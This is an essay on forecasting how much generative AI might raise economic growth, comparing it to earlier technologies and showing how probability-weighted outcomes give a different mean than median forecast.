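The richest countries have no more advanced economies to copy. If AI produced useful inventions much faster than firms could apply them, those countries could instead catch up with their own research. About 10 percent a year would be a reasonable estimate of how fast they could grow by doing so. That is probably optimistic, because Japan, South Korea and China are the successful cases of catching up, and many other poor countries with access to the same methods grew much more slowly.

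### Tools for research

Baily and colleagues use the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope to represent inventions whose gains last for different lengths of time. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues concluded from "suggestive evidence" that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

The evidence that AI resembles the dynamo is fairly good. Inventors are building on AI models. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT as an example, because its chat window let people use models that had previously required some programming. Coding assistants and AI agents followed. The underlying technology is also improving. A $349 graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of computing fell by more than a fifth a year on average.

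Like the microscope, generative AI can be a tool for research. It can fill in missing parts of a blurred image, find patterns in huge collections of text, and help engineers test designs on a computer model before building them. But the measures of how much researchers gain from it are weak. The number of AI patents rose by about half after 2018 and then levelled off, and these patents are for AI itself, not for discoveries made with it. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI alongside research when talking to investors, which is a small number and little evidence of results. Scientists' use of Anthropic's Claude is better evidence, because their share of its use is far larger than their share of jobs. Baily and colleagues say it is still unclear whether AI-drafted research papers and grant applications save time once checking is included.

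Baily and colleagues don't estimate how much growth AI will add. Researchers also gained many new tools during the 150 years when growth stayed near 2 percent, so the comparison with earlier research tools suggests a lasting gain rather than a higher growth rate. They also say that earlier AI and other information technology already contribute to current growth, and that this contribution may be fading, so generative AI might only replace it.

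Science as a whole may be a better comparison than any one instrument. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. At the start of that period, world output took around a century to double. He suggested, cautiously, that industrial growth came from specialists sharing written results, though the evidence is only a rough match between two growth rates. If he is right, a change in how people do research once raised the growth rate of the whole economy, but this took about 150 years. Comparing AI to a single instrument such as the microscope would probably understate the effect of AI that could do the research itself, because a person still has to look through a microscope and decide what to investigate.

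### Combining the comparisons

AI partly fits several of these classes, and there is no rule for choosing the right one (the reference class problem). A forecaster can instead give each possible outcome a probability and work with all of them.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to growth, as a technology like the internet might, and a 10 percent chance that it adds 10 points. The median forecast is 0.5 points. The mean is

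$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.45$$

or almost three times as much. The internet is then a good guide to the most likely outcome and a poor guide to the average. Compounding widens the gap. If growth without AI is 2 percent a year, the economy is 45 percent bigger after 15 years in the likely case and about 450 percent bigger in the unlikely one. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 85 percent.

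Whether the median or the mean matters more depends on the decision. A shop hiring for next year can plan for the median outcome. But suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on a system to support people who lose their jobs. The system would save $20 billion if AI added 10 points to growth and nothing otherwise. If the chance of that growth is 10%, the system saves $2 billion on average, so it is worth building. A government that planned only for the median would not build it.

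The same method works with more than two outcomes. In the table, two forecasters give different weights to the same four outcomes. The gains are round numbers based on the comparisons above.

| Outcome | Extra growth a year | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like computers or the internet | 0.5 points | 80% | 45% |
| Like a large addition to the workforce | 2 points | 13% | 30% |
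| Like rapid catch-up growth | 8 points | 5% | 15% |
| A new growth period, like industry | 28 points | 2% | 10% |
| Median | | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| Mean | | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |

Forecaster A thinks a new growth period very unlikely, but it still provides about a third of A's mean. If the gain in that outcome were 56 points, still far below Hanson's estimate, A's mean would rise from 1.6 to 2.2 and the median would stay the same. The mean therefore depends heavily on the size of that gain, which is the number forecasters know least about. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman describes the extreme case: if a forecaster gives even a tiny weight to a model in which output can become infinite, expected output becomes infinite too. A planner can't use such a mean, so forecasters should publish the probability of each outcome as well as the mean.

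The weights should apply to mutually exclusive outcomes, as in the table. AI could resemble both the dynamo and the microscope, but it can't add both 0.5 and 10 percentage points to growth in the same year.

### Changing the weights

New evidence should change the weights according to how much more likely it is under one outcome than another. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 percent chance of the 10-point gain, and then the time that AI saves each user doubles two years in a row. If that is five times as likely under the large gain as under the small one, the odds of the large gain rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or a 36 percent chance. The mean forecast rises from 1.45 to 3.9 points, while the median stays at 0.5. If instead the time saved does not increase for five years, and that is a quarter as likely under the large gain as under the small one, the chance falls from 10 percent to about 3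 percent and the mean to under 0.8.

Evidence that firms have safely stopped checking AI's work on long tasks would matter much more than the weak productivity figures so far, because AI that doesn't need checking is more like an extra worker. Better tools for scientists would support the comparison with the microscope only if they sped up discoveries outside software.

Hanson's work suggests testing for the approach of a new growth period by checking whether some small part of the economy is already growing at about the new rate. In Christiano's example, an automated part of the economy doubles every one or two years and adds about 5 points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the total. If a sector the size of Anthropic, with revenue of about 0.1 percent of American GDP, doubled every year, it would reach 1 percent of GDP in a little over three years and 10 percent in under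 seven. Hanson warns that fast-growing parts of the economy almost always slow down as they get bigger, so yearly doubling at 1 percent of GDP would be much stronger evidence than yearly doubling now.

The weights are guesses, because no record shows how often a technology like AI adds 10 points to growth. The result depends on them. A 5 percent chance of the large gain gives a mean of about 1 point, and a 20 percent chance gives 2.4. Surveys don't solve this, because most of the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected far less than 10 extra points even if AI progressed rapidly.

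The objection is correct, but it also applies to a forecast based on a single comparison. Someone who assumes AI will be like the internet has given one outcome a weight of 100 percent, which is also a guess, and a more extreme one. Explicit weights at least let other people see the guess and change it.

Many decisions don't need an exact weight either. The support system for people who lose their jobs costs $1 billion and would save $20 billion if the large gain happens, so it is worth building if the chance of that gain is above 5 percent. The government doesn't have to settle whether the chance is 8 or 15 percent, because both are above 5 percent.
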